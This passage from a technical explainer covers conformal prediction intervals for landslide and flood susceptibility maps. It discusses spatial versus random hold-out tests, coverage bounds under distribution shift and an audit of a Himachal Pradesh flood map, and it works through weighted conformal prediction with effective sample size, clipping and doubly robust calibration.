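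A random split of the inventory hides these problems because it puts test places beside calibration places and both beside training places. Suppose 30 mapped landslides lie along one valley side. After a random split, the training set covers most of that valley side, so the classifier's errors are small at the calibration and test places there, and the measured coverage is close to 90%. The target region has no training places nearby, so the errors can be larger there and the coverage lower.

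*GeoDose-CP* (2026) predicts a numerical outcome from satellite data around mines in New South Wales. Coverage fell from 89.6% with a random split to 83.8% with a geographical buffer between the training and test areas, even though the mean interval width rose from 0.128 to 0.310. Mundayatt and colleagues cite performance estimates for landslide models that were 6% to 18% higher with random splits than with spatially separated ones.

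### A limit on the loss

Barber and colleagues proved a limit on how much coverage any departure from exchangeability can cost. For ordinary split conformal prediction, it is:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) × Σ d(R, Rⁱ)

R is the list of nonconformity scores for the n calibration places followed by the new place. Rⁱ is the same list with the new place and the i-th calibration place swapped, and the sum runs over all n calibration places. The function d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the places are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change the distribution of the list, so every distance is 0 and the usual guarantee holds.

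The places can depend on one another in any way. If they are independent, each term in the sum is at most 2d − d², where d is now the distance between the distribution of a single calibration score and that of the new place's score. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that coverage changes by at most d when all the calibration places come from one distribution and the target places from another.

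In the lowland and highland example, the share of highland rises from 20% to 80%, so the distance d between the two mixes of terrain is 0.6. The simpler limit on the coverage loss is then 60 percentage points and the 2d − d² limit is 84, while the true loss is 15. Comparing nonconformity scores instead of terrain gives much tighter limits. The share of scores above q rises from 10% to 25%, and if the two score distributions differ only in that share, d is 0.15. The simpler limit is then 15 points, equal to the true loss, and the 2d − d² limit is about 28.

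The total variation distance between two regions' features can be large for reasons that don't affect the errors. For instance, if longitude is a feature and the regions have no longitudes in common, the distance is 1 and the limit on coverage loss is useless, even though the distance between their nonconformity scores could be zero. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the limit further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller than the total variation distance.

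Barber and colleagues also proved an upper limit on coverage, which allows a rise about as large as the possible fall. They point out that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too high or too low. For example, coverage may fall if outcomes are noisier in the target region, or rise if they are less noisy.

The limit is hard to use mainly because the analyst doesn't know the distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating it impractical without the two probability densities. Features from the target region are not enough to estimate it, because a nonconformity score also depends on the label. With enough labelled places in the target region, the analyst could estimate the distance, but could also just count how often the prediction sets miss the true label.

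## Testing coverage before relying on a map

Counting misses requires labels, and most target regions have few or none. The analyst therefore has to simulate the move to a new region by treating part of the inventory as the target, building the intervals without that part, and then using its labels to count the misses.

### An audit procedure

1. Divide the inventory into regions that resemble the gaps the map has to bridge, such as catchments or districts. If the map is for future years, treat the latest season as one more region.
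2. For each region in turn, train the classifier and compute q without any place from that region. Then form prediction sets for the region's places and compare them with the labels.
3. Repeat the test with randomly chosen places as a control.
4. Report coverage and the shares of one-label, two-label and empty sets for each region, for event and non-event places, and for each score band.
5. Give each figure an uncertainty range that treats a catchment or a storm, rather than a single place, as the unit of evidence.

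Step 2 removes the region from both training and calibration. If the classifier had trained on some of the region's places, its errors there would be too small. If q came partly from the region, it would already reflect the errors that the test is meant to reveal.

In the control, coverage should be close to 90% even for a poor classifier. With 3,000 calibration places and 3,000 independent test places, it should be within about 1.5 percentage points of 90% in 95% of cases. A clear shortfall points to a mistake in the code or the data split rather than a difference between regions.

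Many analysts use square blocks as their regions. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) points out that places at the edge of a block are close to training places in the next one, and that a grid can group unrelated areas, such as those on opposite sides of a river. Dropping training places near the boundary reduces the first problem, and using catchments instead of blocks avoids the second.

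The set sizes in step 4 matter because sets containing both labels always count as hits. A map that uses no model is also a useful comparison. In an inventory with five non-event places for every event, giving every place the set {0} would achieve 83% coverage.

Average coverage over the held-out regions can hide large differences between them. In the air pollution study, the average coverage of Sen and Saha's method fell only from 89.8% of monitors in random tests to 87.9% when they held out whole states, despite the large differences between states described earlier. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting* (2026) maps coverage cell by cell for forecasts five days ahead. With one threshold for the whole globe, coverage was too high in the tropics and near 70% in large areas at middle and high latitudes. Few landslide or flood inventories have enough data for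 such a detailed map, but many could support a map by catchment.

#### Allowing for clusters

In an example with ten catchments of 100 test places each, the measured coverage is 96%, 94%, 93%, 92%, 91%, 90%, 88%, 85%, 78% and 63%, which averages 87%. Misses cluster by catchment, so the analyst treats the ten catchment figures as the data. This gives a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% range of 80% to 94%, which includes the nominal 90%. Treating the 1,000 places as independent would narrow the range to 85% to 89% and lead the analyst to conclude that coverage is below 90%. Because of the clustering, the 1,000 places estimate the average about as precisely as 116 independent places would.

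An analyst can also use a bootstrap that resamples whole catchments. This avoids assuming that the catchment figures follow a normal distribution, but the result is still rough with only ten catchments.

The planner's target region is in effect an eleventh catchment, so the spread in coverage between catchments matters more than the average. The standard deviation is about 10 points, and coverage in the new catchment could plausibly be as low as the mid-60s. Adding more test places in the same ten catchments would hardly reduce this uncertainty.

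Breaking the results down further quickly leaves few places in each group. If true coverage is 90%, coverage measured at 50 independent places will usually fall between 82% and 98%. With five non-events per event, those 50 places include only about eight events, and each one changes the measured coverage at event places by 12 points.

#### Using a few labels from the target

Sen and Saha found that a small labelled sample from a region can predict coverage there fairly well. They randomly split the monitors in each held-out state in half, using the first half to predict coverage and the second to measure it. They based each prediction on the estimated ratio of the typical error size to the size the threshold allowed for. A ratio of 1 predicts 90% coverage, and a ratio of 1.38 predicts about 77%.

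In the six states with the highest ratios, predicted coverage was 76.9% and actual coverage was 74.4%. Across the 19 states with at least 16 monitors, the rank correlation between ratio and coverage was −0.90. The conversion from ratio to coverage assumes bell-shaped errors, which a map of yes-or-no outcomes doesn't have, so a mapmaker would have to count misses directly, which takes more labels.

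### The dispute over spatial hold-out

Researchers disagree about whether holding out whole regions is a fair test for a map that people will use inside the sampled area. The choice of test can greatly change the result. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, cite a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which the model explained between 14% and 53% of the variation, depending on the test. *Challenges in data-based geospatial modeling for environmental research and practice* (2023) cites a case in which random tests gave results up to 40% more optimistic than spatial tests.

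Supporters of spatial hold-out, including Roberts and colleagues (2017) and Ploton and colleagues (2020), argue that randomly chosen test places are too close to training places to show how a model performs elsewhere. Wadoux and colleagues objected in "Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy" (2021) that separating the test places from the training places forces the model to extrapolate, even if making the map rarely requires it. They recommend testing on a probability sample, in which every cell of the mapped area has a known chance of selection, and consider random hold-out a possible fallback.

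Both sides, including Wadoux and colleagues, found that random hold-out greatly overstates accuracy when the data are clustered. Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated and extended the simulation by Wadoux and colleagues, which predicts forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin from 28 features. Random hold-out estimated the error well when the training places were scattered at random over the area, but understated it when they were clustered. Spatial blocks overstated the error when the places were scattered at random.

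Linnenbrink and colleagues propose matching test groups to the map by distance. Their software measures how far the map's cells are from the nearest training place, then chooses test groups with similar distances to the remaining training places. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an earlier version of this method for the R programming language. In the simulation, matching gave reliable estimates for every sampling pattern except the one where the model was applied to an entirely new region, where both the matched and spatial tests were too optimistic.

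These studies measured prediction error, but the same argument applies to coverage. In the hypothetical example below, coverage falls with distance from the nearest training location.

| Distance to nearest training place | Coverage | Random test places | Places in held-out regions | Map cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 km | 92% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 to 5 km | 88% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Over 5 km | 74% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
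| Average coverage | | 91% | 77% | 86% |

Coverage is 91% in the random test and 77% in the regional test, but 86% over the map. An analyst who has run both tests can calculate the map figure by grouping the test places by distance and weighting each group's coverage by its share of the map. This assumes that coverage depends only on distance, which may be reasonable within one kind of terrain but not across a boundary where the cause of the event changes.

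For most susceptibility maps, random hold-out is probably less realistic than regional hold-out, because recorded events are clustered. Regional hold-out is the natural choice when the target area lies outside the area covered by the inventory, but it may still overstate coverage there.

A probability sample of a map's cells would show whether its intervals reach their stated coverage, but *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* notes that ecologists rarely have one. Susceptibility maps are also harder to test because events are rare. If 1% of cells had a landslide, a simple random sample of 300 cells would contain about three landslide cells. It would be more efficient to draw, say, 100 cells from each score band and weight each band's results by its area.

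### Shift detectors

Comparing the features of the calibration places with those of the target region avoids the expense of collecting labels, but it does not measure coverage directly. Several statistical tests make this comparison. A classifier two-sample test, for example, trains a second classifier to tell the two groups of places apart. If it succeeds, the features differ.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined whether such tests can predict a loss of coverage, using eight supply-chain tasks such as predicting the payment terms of an order. Lee trained classifiers on records from before February 2020, calibrated them at a nominal 90% on half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested them on later records from the COVID-19 pandemic. Although all eight tasks went through the same change of period, average coverage fell by only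 0.1 percentage points in one task and by more than 70 points in three others, relative to the half of the February–July records not used for calibration.

Three shift detectors gave a positive result for all eight tasks, so they could not separate the harmless cases from the severe ones. The rank correlation between the strength of the detected shift and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19, though with only eight tasks this estimate is very imprecise. For one detector, the population stability index, Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, while the conventional cut-off is 0.1. But the two-sample classifier distinguished the periods almost perfectly in every task, so it could not rank the tasks by strength of shift.

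This is partly because some of the features were transaction numbers, nearly all of which are new in any later period. Longitude has the same effect on a map.

The classifiers' confidence was no better as a warning. In the three tasks with the largest losses, they became less accurate but more confident, concentrating their scores on fewer labels, which lowered the average entropy of their predictions. On a susceptibility map, this would produce more cells with scores near 0 or 1, and therefore narrower intervals.

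Lee also ran a placebo test that mapmakers could copy, using the same tasks but training on 2018, calibrating on the first half of 2019 and testing on the second half. Coverage fell by at most 2 points in every task. This suggests the large losses came from the disruption of 2020 rather than the passage of time alone, although the placebo classifiers also had a shorter training period.

In another experiment, closer to mapping, Lee trained a model on forest cover data from two wilderness areas, calibrated it on a third and tested it on a fourth. Coverage fell by 81.8 points, and the loss was severe in all ten runs. The dominant trees differ between these areas, so the test is extreme, but users of susceptibility maps often calibrate in one region and map another.

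Lee proposes a different warning sign, the share of total feature importance that belongs to the most important feature. Over 16 tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. However, Lee left out tasks with three classes or fewer, because prediction sets with so few labels behave differently. The one three-class dataset had a high share, yet its coverage rose by 7 points. Within the supply-chain data, the correlation was only 0.30 for random forests, which are common in susceptibility mapping. There is little reason to use this measure on a two-class map.

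A positive result from a shift detector is a reason to collect labels in the target region, but it does not measure how much coverage has been lost. A negative result does not rule out a shift, because a concept shift may not show up in the features.

### Area of applicability

Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma introduced the area of applicability in 2021 to identify the individual cells where a model is extrapolating. For each cell, the software computes a dissimilarity index, which measures how far the cell's features are from those of the training locations and can give important features more weight. The cut-off is based on the dissimilarities found during cross-validation. Cells above the cut-off are outside the area, and the analyst should not assume that the tested accuracy holds there.

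The area therefore depends on the test. With random hold-out, the test places closely resemble the training places, so the cut-off is low and the area is small. Linnenbrink and colleagues point out that the high accuracy from a random test applies only to this smaller area. In their simulation, the estimated errors were closer to the true errors when they counted only cells inside the area.

In *Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping*, Hints, Aunap and colleagues (2026) compared the area of applicability with prediction intervals for soil organic carbon in Estonia. They used 1,004 soil samples and 16 environmental features to compute 90% intervals in five ways. Overall coverage was between 90% and 94%. Only about 1.7% of the country's pixels were outside the area of applicability.

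Dissimilarity and interval width were only weakly related. Intervals were slightly wider outside the area on average, but some unfamiliar places had narrow intervals and some familiar places had wide ones. For the method that predicts error size from the features, the rank correlation was −0.24, so intervals tended to be narrower in less familiar places. Hints and colleagues recommend publishing both measures together or leaving out predictions outside the area. This advice applies even more to a susceptibility map with a single threshold q, because its interval widths cannot reflect dissimilarity.

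The study compared dissimilarity with interval width, so it did not test whether coverage is lower outside the area. It does show that coverage estimates for individual groups can rest on few samples. Coverage in wetlands ranged from 89% to 100% across the five methods, but with only 35 wetland samples, that is a difference of four samples.

The index also misses differences that the features don't record. For example, the riverside cells below glacial lakes in Himachal Pradesh could all be inside the area of applicability.

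### The flash flood map of Himachal Pradesh

Sharma and Sharma published their flood map in March 2026, with enough detail for a partial audit. They labelled a place as flooded if its Sentinel-1 satellite radar signal was more than 3 decibels weaker in the monsoon season than in the dry season, and kept only gentle slopes within two kilometres of a river channel. This gave 2,500 flood points for 2018 to 2022 and 500 for 2023. They added five non-flood points for each flood point. They computed the threshold from 2,968 places in the earlier years and tested it on 2,973 places from 2023. Holding out a whole year is a stricter test than a random split.

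The 2023 coverage of 82.9% is 7.1 percentage points below the nominal level. If all the places were independent, sampling error in the calibration and test sets together would have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The gap is nine times that, so sampling error would not plausibly explain it.

The flood points are clustered, though, and those from 2023 are mostly in the Beas, Sutlej and lower Chenab valleys. If both sets were made up of clusters of 100 places, and misses within a cluster had a correlation of 0.2, each set would give only as much information as about 143 independent places, and the gap would be two standard deviations. This is a pessimistic assumption, because five-sixths of the places are non-flood points, which are probably more spread out. The shortfall is much more likely to be real than due to chance, but only a bootstrap by valley could show how large it is.

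The coverage shortfall could not have been detected from accuracy. The AUC for 2023 was 0.892, slightly above the average of 0.881 from the tests on held-out regions.

#### Coverage by score band

The next table compares the reported coverage with what calibrated scores would give if every set had exactly one label.

| Score band | Coverage in 2023 | Coverage with calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
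| Low (below 0.30) | 96.3% | 70% to 100% |
| Moderate (0.30 to 0.50) | 60.9% | 50% to 70% |
| High (0.50 to 0.70) | 45.3% | 50% to 70% |
| Very high (above 0.70) | 59.3% | 70% to 100% |

Accurate scores would produce the 60.9% coverage seen in the moderate band, even though the nominal level is 90%. Coverage in the high band is at least 5 points below its expected range, although empty sets could account for that. In the very high band the shortfall is at least 11 points and harder to explain. For any constant q between 0.30 and 0.70, every place in this band gets the set {1}, so the 59.3% coverage is the share of these places with a recorded flood. If the scores were calibrated, that share would be above 70%.

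#### Three explanations

Sharma and Sharma think that errors in the radar labels are the likely cause of the low coverage in the upper bands. This is partly plausible, because radar shadow in steep valleys can hide a flood or look like one, and forest weakens the signal. But at a place with the set {1}, a flood that the radar missed lowers the measured coverage, while a false flood raises it. If 85% of the places in the very high band really flooded, the radar would have to have missed three in ten of those floods to bring the recorded share down to 59%.

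However, the training and calibration labels came from the same radar method. Label noise that stays the same from year to year can make coverage uneven between bands but leaves overall coverage at 90%.

Research on noisy labels doesn't predict a loss of coverage here either. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) found that sets calibrated on noisy labels usually cover the true labels more often than the target rate. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that coverage can be too high or too low, depending on the errors. Both papers consider coverage of clean labels, but the test labels from 2023 used here were no cleaner than the others. Label noise could explain the overall shortfall only if it was worse in 2023. Sharma and Sharma suggest comparing the radar labels with optical images of individual floods, which would help to settle this if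 it covered both periods.

Overconfident scores would directly explain the very high band. But neither overconfidence already present in the calibration years nor constant label noise can explain the 82.9%.

Something must therefore have changed between the calibration years and 2023, unless clustering or a calculation error produced the gap. The obvious candidate is the exceptional monsoon of that year. Two further results would help to test this. The first is coverage on the random 20% of 2018–2022 places that Sharma and Sharma also set aside. They write that they checked it, but they report a figure only for 2023. Coverage near 90% on those places would suggest that something about 2023 caused the gap, while coverage near 83% would suggest a fault in the procedure. The second is coverage in a placebo test like Lee's, which calibrates on 2018 to 2021 and tests on 2022.

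#### What the intervals measure

The study's text gives 0.32 as the mean half-width of the test intervals, but a figure caption gives it as their mean width. Neither reading fits the coverage figures if q is constant. With a half-width of 0.32 everywhere, places that score between 0.32 and 0.68 would get empty sets, which never contain the outcome. The moderate band could then reach 60.9% coverage only if most of its places scored between 0.30 and 0.32. If 0.32 is the mean width after the intervals are cut off at 0 and 1, q can be no larger than 0.32, and the same problem arises.

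A third reading, that 0.32 is half of the average width after the cut-off, works better. It puts q between 0.32 and 0.64, and a value near 0.5 would produce coverage in every band. Nearly every set would then have one label, and coverage would equal the classifier's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. This reading makes the 82.9% less impressive, because giving every place the set {0} would have covered 83% or 84% of the same test points. The sets would also have missed about half of the floods, since the classifier scored 50.4% of the 2023 floods below 0.5.

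Even this reading leaves a contradiction. Sharma and Sharma report that about 28% of the 2023 floods, or roughly 140 places, scored below 0.30. With q near 0.5, all of them would be misses in the low band. But that band's coverage of 96.3% and the overall coverage of 82.9% together allow at most 81 misses. A q of 0.7 or more would turn some of these misses into hits, but would also raise coverage in the two middle bands to 100%. The coverage figures and the flood scores therefore seem to come from different models or different definitions of the bands.

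Sharma and Sharma write that they applied conformal prediction to the best-performing model, which could mean either of two models. One is the graph neural network that produced the scores on the published map. It passes information between connected watersheds and gives one score to each of 460 sub-watersheds. The other is the stacking ensemble they used for the 2023 accuracy test, which combines several ordinary classifiers and scores individual points. If q came from the ensemble's errors and they then placed it around the network's scores, the 90% coverage would not apply to the map even in an ordinary year, because a threshold is valid only for the model whose errors produced it. Their scripts are public, so other researchers can look there for which model they used.

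The size of the priority areas is also uncertain. The 1,200 square kilometres mentioned earlier, for land with very high scores and narrow intervals, comes from a table of recommended actions. The discussion and conclusion give 4,409 square kilometres for the same combination, but elsewhere in the study that figure is the area of the whole very high class, regardless of interval width. An agency planning early-warning systems would need to know which figure is right.

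The study doesn't report coverage by region or separately for flood and non-flood places, or how many prediction sets were empty or had two labels. The regional figures would take little extra work. Sharma and Sharma had already grouped the sub-watersheds into five compact blocks and held out each block in turn to measure the AUC. They could get coverage for each block by computing q from the other four and counting the misses in the one held out. The figure for the mostly Trans-Himalayan block, where most floods have a different cause, would be the most useful.

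## Reweighting the calibration data to match the target region

If the target region differs from the calibration data only in its mix of terrain, an analyst can restore average coverage there without new labels. In the lowland and highland example, the calibration set is 80% lowland and 20% highland, the target region is the reverse, and coverage falls from 90% to 75%. To correct this, the analyst gives highland places more weight and lowland places less, so that the calibration set matches the target region's mix, and then takes the threshold from the weighted data. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. It assumes that the regions differ only by a covariate shift.

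### The weighted threshold

The weight of a place with features x is its density ratio, which measures how much more common those features are in the target region than in the calibration set:

w(x) = share of target places with features x ÷ share of calibration places with features x

In the example, lowland places get a weight of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and highland places get 0.80/0.20 = 4. For continuous features, probability densities replace the shares.

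To find the threshold for a new place with features x, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Compute the nonconformity scores of the n calibration places as usual.
2. Give calibration place i the normalised weight pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).
3. Give the remaining weight, w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)), to a nonconformity score of infinity.
4. Add up the weights from the smallest score upwards, and take as q the first score at which the total reaches 1 − α.

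The weight at infinity stands for the new place, whose nonconformity score is unknown. It has the same role as the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula. If all the weights are equal, each is 1/(n + 1) and q is the same as before.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration places. The 800 lowland places have a total weight of 200, and the 200 highland places have a total of 800. At the old threshold, 40 lowland and 60 highland places are misses. These misses are 10% of the places, but their weight is 10 + 240 = 250 out of 1,000, or 25%, which is the true miss rate in the target region. The weights can therefore be used to measure the problem as well as to correct it.

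The analyst now raises the threshold until the misses carry only 10% of the total weight. This might happen with misses at 16 lowland and 24 highland places, which have a combined weight of 4 + 96 = 100. Coverage in the target region is then 90% again, apart from a small adjustment for the weight at infinity. This is still a weighted average of 98% coverage in the lowland and 88% in the highland.

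Unlike the ordinary threshold, the weighted threshold varies between cells, because a larger w(x) puts more weight at infinity and can raise q. With 1,000 calibration places, the weight at infinity is 0.4% for a highland cell and 0.02% for a lowland cell, so the difference is negligible. With 50 places, the weights are about 7% and 0.5%, and highland cells would get visibly wider intervals. The extra width reflects how underrepresented the terrain is in the calibration set, not how large the classifier's errors are there. The calculation is fast even for a million cells, because the software can sort the calibration scores once and then look up each cell's threshold.

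### Why the weights restore coverage

Suppose someone lists the features and labels of all n + 1 places but does not say which one came from the target region. If the places were exchangeable, each would be equally likely to be that one. Under a covariate shift, places with features that are common in the target region are more likely to be it.

To compare two candidates for the new place, we compare the probability of the whole list under each. The label probabilities are the same in both cases because a place with given features has the same event probability in either region. Only the candidate's features matter, and they multiply the list's probability by w(xᵢ). The chance that place i is the new one is therefore its weight divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. In a list of two lowland places and one highland place, the highland place has a 4/4.5, or 89%, chance of being the new one.

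The new place's nonconformity score is thus a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with the normalised weights as probabilities, so it has at least a 1 − α chance of being at or below the weighted quantile of the full list. The analyst doesn't know the new score, but replacing it with infinity doesn't change whether the new place is covered, for the same reason as in the unweighted proof.

Tibshirani and colleagues call data weighted exchangeable if their joint density factors into one weight for each place and a function that doesn't depend on the order of the places. Independent draws from two regions meet this condition if every kind of place in the target region can also occur in the calibration set. Unlike the ordinary coverage guarantee, the guarantee for weighted exchangeable data has no useful upper limit, because coverage can be far above 90% when one place has a large share of the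 weight.

Susceptibility inventories often violate the covariate-shift assumption even without a change of region, because analysts sample events more heavily than non-events. Weighting by features alone then gives 90% coverage for a hypothetical region with the target region's terrain and the inventory's inflated event rate. An analyst who knows the sampling ratio can correct for this, since weighted exchangeability allows weights that depend on the label. If the sample has one event per five non-events and the landscape has one per 99, each non-event place should get 19.8 times the weight of an event place, multiplied by any weight for its features.

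### Estimating the density ratio

Analysts rarely know w(x), but they can estimate it from features alone. Tibshirani and colleagues label the calibration places 0 and a sample of target places 1, and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If this classifier gives a place the probability r(x) of coming from the target region, its estimated weight is the odds:

ŵ(x) = r(x) / (1 − r(x))

Suppose the analyst compares the 1,000 calibration places with 10,000 randomly chosen map cells, of which 2,000 are lowland and 8,000 highland. The odds that a place comes from the map sample are 2,000 to 800, or 2.5, if it is lowland and 8,000 to 200, or 40, if it is highland. Both odds are ten times the true weight because the map sample is ten times as large as the calibration set, but this factor cancels when the weights are normalised.

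Mapmakers are well placed to reweight the calibration data because they already have the features of every cell in the target region, although calibration places are scarce. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, cite a result by Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès that the expected loss of coverage is at most the average absolute error of the estimated weights. It is hard to show that this error is small when some true weights are very large.

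Reweighting worked well on the airfoil data, where ordinary conformal prediction had covered only 82.2% of the shifted test set. Average coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or random forests. The test was favourable because the data had only five features and the shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Random forests produced much longer intervals in some trials. When the researchers applied the weights to data with no shift, logistic regression made almost no difference and random forests made coverage slightly more variable, so correcting unnecessarily with a simple model does little harm.

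### Effective sample size

Coverage in the airfoil experiment varied more from trial to trial with weights than it did for ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data. The reason is that a few heavily weighted places largely determine the threshold. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

In the lowland and highland example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16 = 3,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/3,250, or about 308. To test whether the smaller effective sample size explained the spread of coverage under weighting, Tibshirani and colleagues ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted airfoil data, with calibration sets cut to the effective size. The spread closely matched that of the weighted method.

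The formula is only a rule of thumb. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derived the spread for large calibration sets and known weights:

variance of coverage ≈ (1/n) × average over target places of w(x) × (hit − c)²

Here "hit" is 1 if the prediction set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise, and c is the intended coverage. In the example, with 98% coverage in the lowland and 88% in the highland, the standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points. About 264 unweighted places would give the same standard deviation, rather than 308, because the misses are concentrated in the heavily weighted highland places. Without weights, 1,000 places would give a standard deviation of 0.95 points. Clustering in the inventory would increase the standard deviation further.

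Pournaderi also proved that this result doesn't depend on the largest possible weight, as long as the average squared weight is finite. A very large weight does little harm if it is rare enough. If the average squared weight is infinite, coverage converges more slowly. In one such case, halving the error takes about eight times as many places, rather than four times as many.

Estimated weights can give a smaller spread than true ones. Suppose a random calibration set contains 180 highland places instead of the expected 200. The true weight of 4 would leave the highland underrepresented, while a weight estimated from the same places would be higher, which corrects the shortfall. The gain is negligible in the lowland and highland example, and Pournaderi proved the result only for ratio models with a fixed number of parameters. Analysts who measure uncertainty with a bootstrap still have to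 re-estimate the weights in every resample to reproduce the correct spread.

### When weighting fails

#### Terrain that is missing from the calibration set

Reweighting can't correct for terrain that the calibration set doesn't contain. If 15% of the target region lies on a rock type with no calibration places, and weighting restores 90% coverage on the rest, overall coverage could be anywhere from 76.5% to 91.5%, depending on the classifier's errors on that rock type.

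The estimated weights may not reveal target terrain that has no counterpart in the calibration data. In the airfoil experiment, random forests sometimes gave a data point a probability of exactly 1 of coming from the target set, which makes its weight infinite. Logistic regression would usually extrapolate and return a finite weight with no warning. One check is to divide each calibration place's estimated odds of coming from the target set by the ratio of target to calibration sample sizes, then average the results. The average should be close to 1 if the calibration data cover the whole target region. In the example, a good estimate would give about 0.85, because 15% of the target region has no counterpart. The analyst should mark such terrain as unsupported on the map, or give it both labels.

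#### A new place with too much weight

If the weight at infinity is greater than α, the weights of the calibration scores add up to less than 1 − α. The threshold is then infinite, so the cell gets both labels and a score interval from 0 to 1. To avoid this at a 90% level, the total weight of the calibration places must be at least nine times the weight of the new place. With 24 lowland calibration places weighted 0.25 each and six highland places weighted 4 each, the total is 6 + 24 = 30, but a highland cell needs 9 × 4 = 36. Every highland cell, or 80% of the map, would therefore get both labels.

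In *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) also applied weighted conformal prediction to the airfoil data, but split and weighted the data differently from Tibshirani and colleagues. Their intervals were infinite more than 90% of the time. They capped these at a width of 50, although the recorded noise levels span only about 38 decibels. Average coverage was 99% and average width was 47.71, so the intervals met the coverage guarantee but were so wide that they gave almost no information about the outcome. The difference from the earlier 91.0% coverage shows how much results can depend on the details of the shift and the weights, even with the same data.

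Software that leaves out the weight at infinity always returns a finite threshold, which would hide this problem. Analysts should check that their code includes this weight and report the share of cells with an infinite threshold.

#### A few dominant calibration places

A single calibration place can also have too much influence. If one of 300 places has 15% of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, the effective sample size is only about 40. If the dominant place has a nonconformity score of 0.9, q must be at least 0.9 for every cell, because any lower threshold would leave more than 10% of the weight above it. If its score is 0.05 instead, q only has to cover about 88% of the other places. Whether that one slope happened to fail would therefore determine how informative the whole map is. The largest normalised weight is easy to report alongside the effective sample size,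 and shows which inventory entries an analyst should double-check.

#### Clipping

Many analysts limit extreme weights. Tibshirani and colleagues kept the random forest probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, which capped the odds at 99. Clipping makes the threshold more stable, but the weighted calibration set no longer matches the target region.

Suppose the analyst in the lowland and highland example caps the weights at 2. The effective sample size rises from 308 to 424, but the highland share of the weighted mix falls from 80% to two-thirds. If the intervals still miss highland places six times as often as lowland ones, average coverage in the target region is about 88.5%.

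Wang and Goel clip the weights while estimating them instead of afterwards, which makes the estimates less variable. They then estimate the share of the target region's weight that clipping has removed, which is one minus the average clipped weight, and raise the nominal level to compensate. In simulations and on wildlife camera photographs, this gave steadier coverage than ordinary weighting when some weights were very large. The method is practical only if clipping removes little of the weight. In the example it removes 40%, and if all of that belonged to misses, no nominal level below 100% would make up for it. The clipping limit is also hard to choose by cross-validation, because the measure of fit becomes unstable when large weights are allowed.

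*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) warns against confusing the deliberate bias from clipping weights with errors in estimating them. An analyst who knows the true weights can calculate how much bias clipping adds, but if the weights are badly estimated, the size of the error that remains after clipping is unknown.

#### Many correlated map layers

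Each additional layer gives the second classifier another way to tell the regions apart, and the better it separates them, the more extreme the weights become. If a feature is normally distributed with the same spread in both regions and its mean differs by d standard deviations, the effective sample size is e^(−d²) times the original. A difference of half a standard deviation in one feature reduces the effective sample size to 78% of the original. The same difference in ten independent features reduces it to 8%, or 82 for a sample of 1,000 places, even if the analyst knows the true weights.

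Correlated layers can reduce the effective sample size just as much. Suppose elevation and temperature have a correlation of −0.95 in both regions. The target region is half a standard deviation higher than the calibration region but equally warm, because it lies further south. Places that are both high and warm are rare in the calibration set, so those few get very large weights. With these two layers alone, the effective sample size again falls from 1,000 to about 77.

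### Methods that build on weighting

#### Doubly robust calibration

Yang and colleagues combine the weights with a model of the classifier's errors. This model predicts the probability that each place's nonconformity score is below a candidate threshold. The analyst averages these predictions over the target region, then adds the weighted average difference between actual and predicted results at the calibration places to estimate coverage. The analyst uses the lowest threshold at which the estimated coverage reaches 90%.

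Suppose the true miss rates at some threshold are 2% in the lowland and 12% in the highland, which average to 10% over the target region. The analyst has estimated the weights as 0.5 and 3, when the true weights are 0.25 and 4, and the error model predicts miss rates of 2% and 9%.

| Method | Estimated miss rate in the target region |
|---|---|
| Weights alone | 8.0% |
| Error model alone | 7.6% |
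| Both combined | 9.4% |
| True rate | 10.0% |

The combined estimate is more accurate because its error depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the error model. If either one is correct, the remaining error comes only from the limited amount of data, a property called double robustness. The method also uses the same threshold everywhere, so a new location with a large weight can't make the threshold infinite.

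On the airfoil data, the version that Yang and colleagues recommend had 90% coverage and an average width of 25.79, little more than half the width from weighted conformal prediction. It divides the data into three parts, one each for the prediction model, the two corrections and the threshold. A small landslide inventory may not have enough places to divide this way. A version that divides the data into two parts had only 88% coverage.

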